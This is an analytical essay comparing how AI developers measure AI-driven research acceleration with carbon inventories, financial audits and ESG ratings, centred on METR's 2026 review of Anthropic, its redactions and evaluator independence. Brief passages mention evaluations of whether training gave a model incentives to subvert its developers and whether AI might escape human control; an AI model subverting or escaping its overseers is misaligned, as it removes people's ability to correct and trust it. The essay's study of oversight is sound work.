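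An automation share resembles an emissions inventory. When Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, it is describing work that took place. Someone with access to the records could rate the same tasks again and might get 20%, but both raters would be using the same evidence.

An acceleration factor resembles a reduction claim because it compares the progress a company made with the progress it would have made without AI:

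AI's part = growth with AI ÷ growth without AI

Suppose a developer's models now improve twice as fast as they did in an earlier period. The developer has also bought more chips and hired more people, which would have raised the rate to 1.3 times the old one without any help from AI. AI therefore multiplied the rate by 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5. Reporting the full doubling as AI's effect would include the gains from the extra chips and staff.

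The answer changes a lot with the assumption about growth without AI:

| Growth with AI | Growth without AI (assumed) | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The company could not have recorded anything that distinguishes these four rows. Its models improved at the same rate in all of them, and AI might have led the same 26% of the work. In the last row AI made no difference to the pace, perhaps because it did tasks that weren't holding anything up. Such a task is like a certificate from an old wind farm. The company can properly count it in the automation share, but it doesn't speed anything up.

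Whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold can depend on this distinction. If it promises stronger precautions once progress doubles, it has crossed the threshold in every row, but if it promises them once AI has caused progress to double, it has crossed the threshold only in the first row. METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

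"Without AI" can also mean at least two things, so two developers could both report an acceleration of 1.5 but have measured it against different baselines. One baseline is the same company if it lost its agents tomorrow. It would slow down sharply, because its staff have reorganised their work around them. The other is the company as it would be if it had never had agents. The gap would then be smaller, because it would have hired more engineers and built other tools. OpenAI's survey question about giving up coding agents for three months is closer to the first meaning, while a forecaster asking how much AI has changed the course of research probably wants the second.

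A baseline error distorts an acceleration factor less than a carbon credit, because the factor is a ratio and the credit is a small difference between two large numbers. If growth without AI was 1.5 instead of 1.3, an error of about 15%, the factor attributed to AI falls from 1.54 to 1.33. But most readers care about the speed-up, which is the amount above 1, and that drops by 38%.

### Can better baselines fix this?

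A defender of acceleration figures can reply that drug trials work even though nobody observes the counterfactual there either. Developers could run trials of their own, keep some teams on older tools as a comparison, or agree on a standard baseline.

A trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 programmers and 246 tasks on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to prefer a trial to a survey.

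Such trials may be getting harder to run. In 2026 METR reported that programmers in a later experiment were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out makes it look less useful. Trials also measure single tasks, and under Amdahl's law research as a whole usually speeds up by less.

A holdout keeps a group off the new tool for longer than a trial of single tasks does. For example, a developer could leave ten of its hundred research teams on last year's model for three months and compare their progress with that of the other ninety. This would capture some effects that a trial of single tasks misses, such as waiting for a colleague's review. But the ten teams would still use code and results that the other teams produced with the new model, which would narrow the gap. The comparison would also measure the benefit of the new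 model over the old one, not over having no AI.

With a standard baseline, every developer would use the same assumption about growth without AI. For example, developer A might grow at 2.0 times its old rate and assume it would have grown at 1.25 times that rate without AI, while developer B grows at 1.8 times its old rate and assumes 1.0. A would report a factor of 1.6 and B would report 1.8. If both used 1.25, A would still report 1.6 but B would report 1.44, reversing their order. The shared baseline might be wrong for both companies, but readers would know that the difference between their figures didn't come from the companies' own assumptions.

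Carbon markets have tried versions of these remedies with mixed results, and direct measurement helped most. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024), Annelise Gill-Wiehl, Daniel Kammen and Barbara Haya found that cookstove projects in their sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. Projects using the method that metered fuel use had received only 1.5 times as many. Much of the original error came from surveys and assumptions about how people cook, and metering removed part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI could likewise replace some of their surveys and AI ratings with measured times.

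California's forest programme gives credits to forests that store more carbon than the regional average. This standard baseline stops landowners from inventing one for each project, but Grayson Badgley and colleagues, in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022), estimated that 29.4% of the credits they analysed were still excessive. The averages combined different kinds of forest, and projects tended to be in places where the trees naturally held more carbon than the average. The study corrected only for that error and didn't test whether the owners would have cut the trees down, so the full error may be larger.

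An AI standard could have the same flaw. If it assumed that every developer's growth without AI would be 1.25, a company that had just tripled its chips would look as if AI had transformed its research. The baseline should therefore depend on each developer's growth in compute and staff, which outsiders can check. Researchers would have to estimate how much progress an extra chip or engineer brings, using data from before AI did much of the research. That estimate would be uncertain and would become less useful as research changed.

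Companies may also change their behaviour to suit the baseline. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants produced far more of these waste gases once they could earn credits for destroying the extra amount. A developer that wanted a high acceleration factor could similarly give its holdout teams duller projects or fewer chips. One that wanted to stay under a regulatory threshold could do the reverse.

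This record supports using trials and shared baselines, but not treating their results as measurements of the same quality as an inventory. Developers don't sell acceleration by the unit, so they have less reason to exaggerate it than a seller of credits does, although investors and regulators give them reasons to overstate or understate it. The GHG Protocol's advice to keep different kinds of figure apart seems right here too. A developer could publish its automation share on one line and, on another, its observed growth, its assumed growth without AI and the factor obtained by dividing the first by the second. If observed growth was twice the old rate, and the developer thought growth without AI would have been between 1.1 and 1.6 times the old rate, it would report a factor between 1.25 and 1.8. A reader who disagreed with the assumption could recalculate the factor with another number.

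## Assurance: from the financial audit to METR's review of Anthropic

A developer might report its automation share, growth rate and assumed baseline separately and still get all three wrong. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, so they need someone they trust to do it. Investors rely on auditors to check financial reports, and many companies now hire similar practitioners to check their emissions figures. METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came close to providing such a check for AI acceleration.

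### What an assurance engagement needs

The audit of a company's accounts is the best-known kind of assurance. For most other kinds, practitioners follow ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Assurance under this standard involves three parties. The responsible party, normally the company, is responsible for what it reports. An independent practitioner checks the report, and the intended users, such as investors or a regulator, rely on the result.

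The practitioner needs suitable criteria, which are rules clear enough that two competent people would apply them to the same facts in much the same way. She could check a claim that a company emitted 40,000 tonnes under the location-based method, because the GHG Protocol explains how to calculate that figure, but not a claim that AI had transformed the company's research. She also has to gather enough reliable evidence, decide what size of error would be material (large enough to affect the users' decisions), and put her conclusion in writing.

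Suppose a developer reports that AI leads 2,600 of its 10,000 research tasks, or 26%, and the practitioner decides that an error of 2 percentage points would be material. She picks 200 of the 2,600 tasks at random, compares their records with the definition of "leads", and finds that 30 of them (15%) don't meet it. If the same proportion of all 2,600 don't meet it, 390 tasks are misclassified and the share is about 22%. Allowing for sampling error, the developer has overstated the share by between 2.6 and 5.2 points, which is material even at the low end. She would also have to sample the other 7,400 tasks, because any that AI did lead would raise the share.

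She would then ask the company to correct its figure, and if it refused, she would say so in her conclusion. But this depends on a precise definition of "leads", because if the term is vague, the company can argue about each of the 30 tasks.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3410, which covers greenhouse gas statements, sets out the work for the two levels of assurance side by side. For limited assurance, a practitioner mostly asks questions and makes comparisons. At a data centre, she might ask how staff collect the electricity figures, then compare this year's use with last year's and with the number of servers. If something looks wrong, she has to investigate further. Otherwise, she concludes that she has noticed nothing to suggest a material error.

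For reasonable assurance she would also trace a sample of the figures back to meter readings and electricity bills, repeat the calculations, and test any internal checks she meant to rely on. She could then state positively that the company had prepared its figures according to the criteria in all material respects. Listed companies in the US get both levels from their auditors, who fully audit the annual accounts and do a lighter review, similar to limited assurance, of the quarterly ones.

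Climate laws have mostly started with limited assurance, the lower level. The EU's sustainability reporting directive requires limited assurance, and legislators have dropped an earlier plan to move to reasonable assurance. California's SB 253 starts with limited assurance for scope 1 and 2 emissions and moves to reasonable assurance in 2030. The state's regulator didn't require any assurance for the first reports in 2026.

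The standard ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It covers both levels of assurance and all sustainability topics, and is meant to replace ISAE 3410. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use it if they meet ethics and quality rules comparable to those for accountants. Allowing non-accountants would matter for AI, since few accountants could judge whether Claude led a research task.

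Starting with limited assurance may be a mistake for AI figures. Comparisons can catch errors in electricity figures because a server's approximate consumption is well known, so a figure that is far too low stands out. Nobody knows what automation share to expect from a developer whose agents use a given amount of compute. A practitioner who only asked questions and compared totals would probably miss most errors, so she might need to test samples of tasks from the start.

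Acceleration factors are even harder to assure. ISAE 3410 doesn't cover the parts of carbon accounting they most resemble, which are hypothetical "baseline" information and offset projects whose credits other companies use.

### Does assurance improve the data?

*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (2024), by Florian Berg, Jaime Oliver Huidobro and Roberto Rigobon, found that assurance was associated with higher reported emissions relative to a company's size. One would expect higher figures if practitioners were finding emissions that companies had left out, but not if they were simply approving whatever they received. Klaaßen and Stoll had found many such omissions.

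In *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality* (2018), Brian Ballou and colleagues found that companies whose sustainability reports had assurance were more likely to restate earlier figures, which suggests that someone had caught mistakes in them. A restatement is better than an undetected error, even though it looks bad for the company.

Neither study could compare the reports with the companies' true emissions. Companies often choose when to buy assurance, and a company that buys it may be improving its data anyway. I still take the two results as moderate evidence that assurance helps. But the over-credited carbon projects had auditors too, so assurance can't make up for a method with a generous baseline.

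### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

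Anthropic gave METR's team benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on agents, and counts of code written. The team also held about fifteen interviews, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for the team, did some of the analysis and commented on the work.

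Auditors normally rely on the company for data, because almost all their evidence starts in its systems. They are expected to test whether that data is complete and accurate before using it. METR's team would find this difficult, because it would need to know which models and tests existed to notice that one was missing.

### How METR got to "about twice as fast"

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team disagreed about some of the evidence and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

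The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR described this speedup by saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

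The confidence interval covers only chance variation under one method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1, which leaves hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be some reason to keep 1.9. The public data doesn't show which explanation is right.

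The measured acceleration also depends on the base period. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period and its normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

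The estimate also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, labelled Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, which finished training between July and October. Adding them raised the estimate above the 1.7 in the Haiku card, so an outsider who could see only the released models couldn't have reproduced the 1.9.

The phrase "well-specified tasks" is an important limit. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" work that is harder to define. They include coding problems with tests but not decisions about which research project to abandon. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated. But METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world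 impact, so the error could go in either direction.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident in ruling out one other cause, training compute. Anthropic's training compute had been growing all along, but it hadn't started growing faster, so it couldn't explain why progress had sped up. The full analysis also estimated the contributions of data and algorithmic progress, but those estimates aren't public.

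Better ideas, more staff and luck could still explain some of the acceleration. METR thinks these factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considers that number.

Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Under Amdahl's law, the twelvefold figure needn't conflict with the lower one. If AI made tasks that used to take about 55% of the time 12 times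 as fast and left the rest unchanged, overall progress would double.

The interviews give a better idea of how AI helps. Researchers described it mostly as an assistant, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Some researchers saw "signs of life" that this could soon change.

METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would take effect within twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it isn't confident in its current view. I would give this finding less weight than the growth rate, because it is a forecast and the public can see almost none of the evidence for it.

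### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

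Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He adds that Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

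This argument has some merit. If one training technique explained most of the acceleration, publishing the evidence could well lead other companies to adopt it. The argument is weaker for broad totals, from which a competitor would learn little about what to do. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead, and readers cannot tell which reason applied to a given redaction.

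Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there was no other way to get a report. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

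Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. Investors see the accounts and a short opinion, but not the auditor's working papers. This works tolerably well because the auditor applies published criteria and follows published rules for doing the work, and because in the US a public oversight board inspects audit firms and can read those papers. Investors may also be able to sue a careless auditor. METR's readers have none of these protections. A second evaluator or a government body with access to the full report could supply some of them without revealing anything to competitors.

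### Two counts of one doubling

In September, before METR had finished its review, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Six weeks later, news outlets ran headlines saying that Anthropic was moving twice as fast, which seems to contradict the system card.

It may not be one. Suppose that growth is 1.9 times the old rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, growth would have been 1.18 times the old rate:

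1 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.18

AI's part = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

A factor of 1.6 fits "1.5 or more" but falls short of a doubling due to AI. With the same 80%, total growth would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate for AI's part to reach 2. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so METR's figures don't rule out a doubling due to AI.

People who have read both documents may still disagree about what follows from them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. One difficulty is that the base periods differ. The version of the threshold that Chan and colleagues quoted compares progress with 2018–2024, while METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If progress was slower in the earlier years, Anthropic could pass its threshold before METR's ratio reached 2.

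METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

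An auditor would call this a question of materiality. A difference of 0.03 matters here because the threshold is 2, though it hardly would in most contexts. Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader of the public version would probably have thought Anthropic was further below the threshold than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The analysis that McCandlish promised in November should also show where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That could give METR, or someone else, a figure to check. For the check to be useful, Anthropic would need to state the base period, the models it included and how it separated AI's contribution from other factors.

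### An estimate and a check

In an assurance engagement, the company states a figure and the practitioner tests it. In the acceleration assessment, METR chose the method and produced the figure itself. METR's review of the risk report is closer to assurance, because Anthropic made the claims METR reviewed.

| | METR's acceleration assessment | METR's risk report review | Assurance engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
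| Who makes the claim? | METR | Anthropic | The company |
| What does the reviewer apply? | A method METR chose | Anthropic's threshold and METR's own judgment of the evidence | Published criteria |
| What does the reader get? | About 2, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Risk was low, but the threshold was plausibly crossed | Limited or reasonable assurance |

METR has also rejected a company's argument. In May 2026, after reviewing the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem, in METR's view, was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a lot before fully automating it. When METR reviews a claim in this way, it checks, among other things, whether the company has given adequate information to support the claim.

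An independent estimate can be more useful than a check of a company's own figure. If METR had only tested whether Anthropic calculated AECI correctly, it might have confirmed the arithmetic and never asked about unreleased models or bottlenecks. But independent estimates can be hard to compare across companies. If a different evaluator reviewed OpenAI, included every developer's models and reported 1.4, nobody could tell whether OpenAI was really accelerating less than Anthropic.

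In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in her own name, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She worries that standards can't develop if everyone relies on judgment that outsiders can't examine. She is concerned with loss of control in general, but her argument applies to acceleration too. Evaluators can learn from each public assessment which methods work, and redactions slow that learning.

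Some figures are ready for an ordinary check, though, most obviously safety's share of compute. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an auditor whose client cancelled part of the work would have to consider whether she could still give an opinion.

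### Who pays, and who chooses the reviewer?

Companies pay their financial auditors, which gives an auditor a reason not to upset a large client. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. In its review of Anthropic, it used most of the tokens to analyse data.

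METR also depends on developers for the access it needs to do this work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Developers want to hire people who understand frontier research well enough to assess it, so this will happen again. Auditing has the same problem, and the US makes some former auditors wait a year before taking senior finance jobs at a company they audited.

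Anthropic set out its own test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The post also announced an arrangement, separate from the acceleration assessment, in which six METR employees would work inside Anthropic with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They wouldn't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

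Evaluators have one of three tiers of access. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may criticise in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's. Readers should therefore check which tier a favourable finding came from, because Anthropic could have stopped a first-tier evaluator from publishing an unfavourable one.

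SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, to test how its models behave. Accenture has a business helping clients use Claude, though it seems to pass the test above because it is far too big to depend on Anthropic. Rules for financial auditors restrict close business relationships with the companies they audit, whatever the audit firm's size.

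OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they won't produce an acceleration figure to compare with Anthropic's.

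Apollo's part is set up more like an audit than METR's acceleration work was. It will assess four stated claims, including that training didn't give a model incentives to subvert its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm certain things in writing, and treat a refusal as a serious warning.

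Both developers choose their own evaluators. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, experts see this as a threat to independence, and both developers had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The choice of evaluator matters more here than in financial auditing, because a company that changes auditors must still follow the same accounting rules.

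### Audit levels and audit duties

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for this kind of work. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Limited and reasonable assurance, by contrast, differ mainly in how much work supports the conclusion. A financial auditor stays alert to fraud but still assumes that most of the records are genuine. That assumption may need more testing at a developer whose own agents write and summarise many of the records.

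The scale would help readers compare reviews. They would know that a clean result from a short, low-access audit is weaker evidence than one from months inside the company. The scale wouldn't make the acceleration figures comparable, because two auditors could both work at the highest level and still use different base periods.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not solve this problem either. According to Anthropic, the developers who signed it pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because the pledge allows either, a company could keep it by inviting an evaluator to produce a new estimate, without ever letting anyone check the figures it publishes itself.

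State lawmakers have also taken up the subject. Illinois's SB 315 includes audit duties for frontier developers, and California has pursued a registry of AI auditors. An audit duty means a developer can't choose to go unchecked, and a registry can make it easier to find out who the auditors are. But laws like these can't by themselves supply the audit criteria. If an auditor has to certify a developer's acceleration figure before anyone has agreed what the figure should include, she can only confirm that the developer followed its own method.

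## One body of work, several figures: the rules applied to two developers

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental record, their treatment of people and their governance (how their owners and managers run them). Two agencies can rate the same company in good faith and reach very different results. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) splits this disagreement into three sources: scope, measurement and weight. The same split works for AI automation shares, as two invented developers with identical work can show.

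### Why rating agencies disagree

The study compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

Two ESG ratings differ in scope if one agency considers lobbying and the other ignores it. They differ in measurement if both consider labour practices, but one measures them by staff turnover and the other by court cases. They differ in weight if one agency counts labour practices more heavily in the final score than the other does.

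To separate these sources, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings, with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

These percentages depend on how broad the categories are. Matching only identical indicators would have left no overlap, and all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. But the results were similar with SASB's categories and with data from 2017. They are discouraging for anyone planning a standard, because weights are the easiest thing to agree on and contributed least to the disagreement.

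### Two developers with the same work

Developers A and B did exactly the same work last month. The hours below are the time people would have needed without AI.

| Work | Tasks | Hours | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Experiments | 300 | 600 | 40% |
| Research direction | 100 | 1,200 | None |
| Product engineering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% |

Research direction means deciding what to study and which results to trust. There are few such tasks, but each takes twelve hours, compared with two for a coding task.

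Leaving product engineering aside, AI leads 300 coding tasks and 120 experiments, or 420 of 1,000 tasks. In hours, it leads 600 of coding and 240 of experiments, or 840 of 3,000. Adding product engineering raises both shares:

| | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 42% | 28% |
| Research and product engineering | 56% | 38.5% |

A publishes 28% and B publishes 56%. Both have done their sums correctly, and B looks twice as automated.

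The 28-point gap comes from scope and weight, but how much each contributes depends on which is corrected first. If we start from A's figure, add product engineering and then switch to tasks, scope accounts for 10.5 points and weight for 17.5. If we switch to tasks first, each accounts for 14. Averaged over the two orders, weight accounts for 56% of the gap, far more than the 6% in the ESG study. Weight matters more here because AI leads none of one kind of work and 70% of another, so the share changes a lot when either kind counts for more. The ESG percentages therefore don't show which rule matters most for AI.

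### From a share to a speed-up

Readers often want to turn an automation share into a speed-up. If AI-led work cost people no time at all, and nothing except people's time limited progress, the formula would be:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − AI-led share of hours)

The same work can give three different speed-ups. With a share of 28%, people do the other 72% of the work, so they finish in 72% of the time and the speed-up is 1.39. Including product engineering raises it to 1.63. Reading B's 56% as a share of hours gives 2.27, which would put B past a threshold of doubled progress.

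The mistake gets worse as AI takes over more tasks. If AI led all the coding and experiments, it would lead 90% of research tasks but only 60% of the hours, because people would still spend 1,200 hours on research direction. The correct speed-up would be 2.5, but calculating it from the share of tasks would give 10. Small errors in the share of hours also matter more when that share is high. Raising it from 28% to 29% adds 0.02 to the speed-up, while raising it from 80% to 81% adds 0.26.

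Even with the right share, the formula is only a rough guide. If people spend one hour checking for every four hours of work that AI leads, A's 840 hours require 210 hours of checking, and the speed-up falls from 1.39 to 1.27. If a shortage of chips delays experiments, the speed-up may be smaller still.

The formula can also understate the effect, because it leaves out the time AI saves on work that people lead with its help. If AI also saved a quarter of the 960 hours of coding and experiments that people still lead, A's speed-up would rise from 1.39 to 1.56. Most of Anthropic's other research work was at the "collaborates" level, which may be why its 26% would give a speed-up of only 1.35, even if it were a share of hours, while METR's estimates imply that AI has multiplied the company's rate of progress by about 1.6. The two numbers also measure different things, as the first concerns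 people's time and the second benchmark scores.

### Applying the rules in turn

A shared definition changes nothing in the example, because both developers count only the work that AI leads. It would matter if B also counted collaboration. At Anthropic in August 2026, including collaboration would have raised the figure from 26% to more than 90%.

A boundary rule that counts only research excludes product engineering and lowers B's figure from 56% to 42%. The rule also has to specify the reporting period. If AI's share rises linearly from 1% to 26% over six months, a developer that reports the latest month publishes 26%, while one that reports the average for the period publishes about 13.5%.

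Requiring tasks to be weighted by hours lowers B's figure from 42% to 28%. The hours must date from before AI took over the tasks it now leads, because those tasks would otherwise lose almost all their weight.

B's reconciliation would look like this:

| Step | AI-led work | All work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's published figure | 1,120 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 56% |
| Remove product engineering | 420 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 42% |
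| Weight by hours | 840 hours | 3,000 hours | 28% |

B now reports the same common figure as A. But in the example so far, both developers have rated every task the same way.

### When the raters differ

Suppose B's rating model rates AI's role more highly, with AI leading 60% of the coding and 50% of the experiments. B's headline figure becomes 60.5%. The boundary and weighting rules reduce it to 34%, still 6 points above A's.

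An outsider couldn't tell what causes those 6 points. B would also get 34% if its raters agreed with A's but it estimated that coding would take people twice as long. It might do so by timing programmers who don't know the code, while A times its own staff.

Berg and colleagues could separate the effect of the rater from differences between firms because all six agencies had rated the same firms. They found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A model that scores an agent's code highly might likewise score the agent's analysis too highly.

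AI developers rate only themselves, but if both models rated both sets of records, the results would show how much of the gap between the developers' figures comes from the raters. In the example, A's model would rate both developers at 28% and B's model would rate both at 34%, so the raters would account for the whole difference. An evaluator with access to both companies could run this test without showing either company the other's records.

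Published data suggest that the choice of measurement method can change a figure greatly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares two ways of estimating how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. One extrapolates from benchmarks, and the other uses success rates on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Google's chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers a single period. The internal data give about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, and the benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

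Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist might take as little as a tenth of that. Researchers also give agents messier work than benchmarks contain. The difference between 9 and 16 minutes isn't a reliable basis for ranking the two companies either, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and staff at the two companies may delegate different work.

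Even if the same rater assessed both companies, the baseline would still be unobserved. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. Even a perfectly measured share of 28% wouldn't show which account is more accurate.

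### The older systems and AI compared

| Case | What is measured | Natural unit | Who set the rules | Time to adoption | What compelled it | How many report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research statistics | Spending and staff | Money, full-time equivalents | OECD and national experts | 45 years, from the first manual (1963) to the national accounts (2008) | Governments' need for economic statistics | About 38,500 businesses in the UK alone |
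| Company accounts | Profit, assets and debts | Money | IASB and FASB | About a century to mature and converge | Company and securities law | Listed companies in most large economies |
| Company-defined measures | Mostly adjusted profit | Money | SEC, later the IASB | About two years in the US (2001 to 2003) | A law passed after accounting scandals | Listed companies that choose to publish one |
| Carbon inventories | Greenhouse gas emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | A research institute and a business council | 22 years, from the Corporate Standard (2001) to IFRS S2 (2023) | Investors' questionnaires, then laws | More than 22,000 companies through CDP |
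| ESG ratings | Companies' conduct | None | Each agency | No common standard since the first agency opened in 1983 | Demand from investors | Up to 9,662 companies rated by one agency |
| AI acceleration | Work that AI leads, or the speed it adds | None | Each developer | Regular figures began in 2026 | Nothing yet | Anthropic, OpenAI and, for one period, Google |

The US rule on company-defined measures took two years because the SEC could require companies to reconcile their measures to a figure that already existed. Systems that first needed agreement on the figure itself took decades. AI developers are in the second situation because they have no common figure to reconcile to.

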